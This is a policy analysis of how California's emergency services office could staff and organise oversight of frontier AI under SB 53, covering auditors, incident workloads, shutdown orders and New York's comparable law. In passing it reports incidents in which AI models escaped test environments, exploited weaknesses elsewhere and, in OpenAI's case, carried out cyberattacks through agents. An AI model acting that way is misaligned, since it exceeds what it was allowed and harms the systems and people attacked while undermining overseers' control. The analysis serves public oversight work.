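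CalMatters' list of recommendations includes no additional analysts for Cal OES, which has two positions for SB 53. It does include a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, but the proceeds would go to CalCompute. In a hypothetical case where eight developers each paid auditors $5 million a year, a 10% surcharge would raise $4 million a year. Diverting about 15% of that to Cal OES would double the $618,000 a year it receives for SB 53.

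CalCompute might still help indirectly. With public computing power, state analysts could use an open-weight model to search an incident's transcripts without depending on the company under investigation, as the Hugging Face investigators had to.

Cal OES now also has someone who has worked through questions about carrying out SB 53 in detail. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, discusses how California should sort information about incidents and how detailed developers' frameworks should be. Michael Chen, who co-wrote it, has since moved from the University of Oxford to Cal OES. The report does not give his job there, so it is unclear whether he fills one of the two SB 53 positions.

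The same list of contributors shows who else is hiring. Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar has gone to Anthropic and Dean Ball to OpenAI.

### Auditors who each see a few companies

If two verification organizations each audited a different four of eight large developers, each could compare the six pairs among its own clients. Together they could compare 12 of the 28 possible pairs. Each of the other 16 pairs would include one client of each organization, so only the state could compare them. If four organizations had two clients each, they could compare only four of the 28 pairs.

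These figures assume that an auditor may use what it learns at one company while working at another. Developers would probably resist that in their contracts, since their auditor might also work for a competitor. The state could require auditors, as a condition of their licence, to report suspected common causes to a named agency without telling one client about another. This would cost little and would use people who have already seen the evidence.

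State assignment of auditors could help even more. The advisers suggested considering it to protect independence. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes a related proposal for a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. The paper objects that safety claims still depend on the companies' own evaluations or on outside evaluators they select.

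An official who assigns audits can also plan them so that their results can be compared across companies. For example, the same team could run the same test of biological capabilities at all eight companies in one quarter. Differences in the results would then be more likely to come from the models than from the testers. But the official would need to know which teams are good at which tests, and GovOps would have to hire that person from the same small pool of specialists as everyone else.

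Relying on one team also means that a mistake by that team would affect every company's results, and the results would still agree with one another. If a licensed organization left test environments open to the internet at several developers, as an outside evaluator did in Anthropic's cases, it would itself cause a cross-industry incident. The state therefore could not leave the search for common causes entirely to auditors. It could assign a second team to repeat a sample of the tests.

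### Would verified filings need less expertise?

Supporters of verification could answer that the state does not need many experts if the filings are already reliable and standardised. Investors can compare the accounts of companies in different industries without inspecting the companies themselves, because the accounts follow common rules and an auditor has checked them. Similarly, if every developer reported how often its monitoring caught a planted test case, and a verification organization had confirmed the figures, a generalist at Cal OES could compare them and see which company was behind.

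This would also repair a weakness in SB 53. Singer and colleagues trace the law's approach to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) and summarise it as "trust but verify", meaning that companies design their own safeguards and government checks their claims. Cal OES currently has little means of checking those claims. Licensed organizations would have enough access to the models to do so, and regulators would get the organizations' unredacted findings.

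The comparison with accounting holds only where the measurements mean the same thing. Accountants have had generations to agree on what counts as revenue, while evaluators of frontier models are still replacing tests that have become too easy for new models. Under the November proposals, the verification organizations would also turn the state's standards into test procedures. One organization might give a model a day to attempt a cyberattack, while another might give it a week. Both could certify that the model had failed, and someone at the state would have to notice that the results were not equivalent.

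Verification helps least with the most difficult steps, which are finding common causes of incidents and judging the combined risk from all companies. An auditor can confirm that a company described an incident accurately without knowing that a competitor had a similar one, and checking companies one at a time does not measure their combined risk. The state could therefore use generalists for much of the comparison, but it would still need a few experienced people for these two steps.

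### More reports and less time

The wider definition of an incident would increase the workload before the auditors reduced it. Newsom's announcement refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. Suppose Cal OES received 24 incident reports a year instead of the four in the earlier estimate of its workload. As in that estimate, two people have 1,750 hours a year for reading and analysis, an internal-use summary takes 20 hours and an incident report takes 80. In the last two rows, the auditors' checks halve the time each summary and incident report takes.

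| Case | Summaries | Incident reports | Comparison and public reports | Auditors' findings | Total hours | Share of 1,750 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present law, 4 incidents | 640 | 320 | 490 | – | 1,450 | 83% |
| Wider reporting, 24 incidents | 640 | 1,920 | 490 | – | 3,050 | 174% |
| 24 incidents, with auditors' checks | 320 | 960 | 490 | – | 1,770 | 101% |
| 24 incidents, with auditors' checks and 32 audit reports to read | 320 | 960 | 490 | 640 | 2,410 | 138% |

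Verification could therefore offset nearly all the extra work, but only if the auditors' findings did not add many more documents to read. Even without auditors, four people instead of two would have 3,500 hours, enough for the 3,050 hours of work. By this measure, the proposals would not require a large new agency.

Under the shorter deadline, a developer would have to report within two days of discovering an incident, when it may know what its model did but not why. The Hugging Face investigators needed four weeks, even with far more evidence than a first report would contain. Faster reports would help officials warn other companies in time, but would do little to help find causes unless developers also had to send updates. California could require updates, as the EU code of practice does.

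Officials would have to decide even faster whether to issue a shutdown order. According to UA.News, they could issue one if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the danger had passed.

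To choose that measure, officials would need to know what was going wrong. If a model had escaped through a faulty test environment, closing the environment might be enough. If the model's own behaviour was the problem, officials might have to shut it down everywhere. They would also need to know whether other companies' models were likely to do the same, because shutting down one model would not remove a danger that several shared. An unnecessary order could interrupt services that hospitals and businesses rely on, so the state would have to be able to explain its reasoning to a judge within days.

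A specialist would have to be available at any hour. Keeping one on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for leave. An on-call rota would need fewer people, and the State Warning Center could take the first call. Auditors working on site could tell the state much of what it needed to know. But if the state relied on them alone, a shutdown might depend on people whose next contract came from the company they were reporting.

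### New York's office in a financial regulator

New York's law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act, gives the same kind of work to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers had to register from November 2026, as WXXI News reported in October. Registration gives New York a list of the companies that have to file. California has only thresholds, so Cal OES has to work out whether a company that files nothing is breaking the law.

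Examiners at New York's financial regulator regularly compare confidential information from competing companies and know that several banks can be exposed to the same failure, which is useful experience for cross-industry analysis. The department also funds its supervision by charging the companies it supervises, and a similar levy on AI developers would let the office grow with the industry. But bank examiners have no more experience with frontier models than emergency planners do, so New York also has to recruit evaluators.

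The two states could save each other work, since the largest developers will file in both. SB 53 does not expressly provide for sharing incident reports with other states, and its reference to "appropriate state agencies" most naturally means California's own. The offices could still agree on a common incident form and share their methods, and a developer could consent to a joint review of its reports. Illinois has a similar law, so each of the three states could specialise in one kind of risk. Without an agreement, three small offices might each analyse the same incident and look for the same few experts.

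### Objections and prospects

Several of the largest developers fiercely opposed SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have required outside audits and a kill switch. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, writing that it could restrict development at large companies and hold back innovation that benefits the public. He has since changed his position on both outside audits and a kill switch.

Opposition to audits has weakened since then. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they will commit to third-party monitoring, according to CalMatters. Cuéllar, now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, welcomed the November report's attention to independent evaluation. His published comments did not cover the shutdown power or the limits on using AI to design AI. Those proposals are likely to be more controversial because they would let the state stop a company's work, while an audit mainly requires it to spend money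 and give up some secrecy.

The politics in Sacramento favour at least part of the package. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office in January. His campaign's *Artificial Intelligence* promised firm guardrails, developed with input from industry, for AI that "operates beyond human oversight". After the recommendations came out, he said he would move quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". Those two measures would require the most work from the state's own analysts. If they passed before mandatory audits, Cal OES would have to handle more reports and more urgent decisions without the auditors' help.

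Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, has been elected to Congress and has promised to introduce AI safety legislation there. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, which makes a federal law that simply cancels California's rules less likely. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) still expect that states may move faster than Congress.

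Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the cyberattacks by its agents in the week of the recommendations, without waiting for new legislation. The lawsuit could give the state internal documents that Cal OES has no power to demand, but they would concern only one company, and the court might limit who could read them.

An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028. The Legislature can make a law effective immediately only with a two-thirds vote. Cal OES will therefore probably work under the current definition of an incident for most or possibly all of 2027. Becerra could add analysts sooner, because his first budget proposal is due in January and the budget year begins in July.
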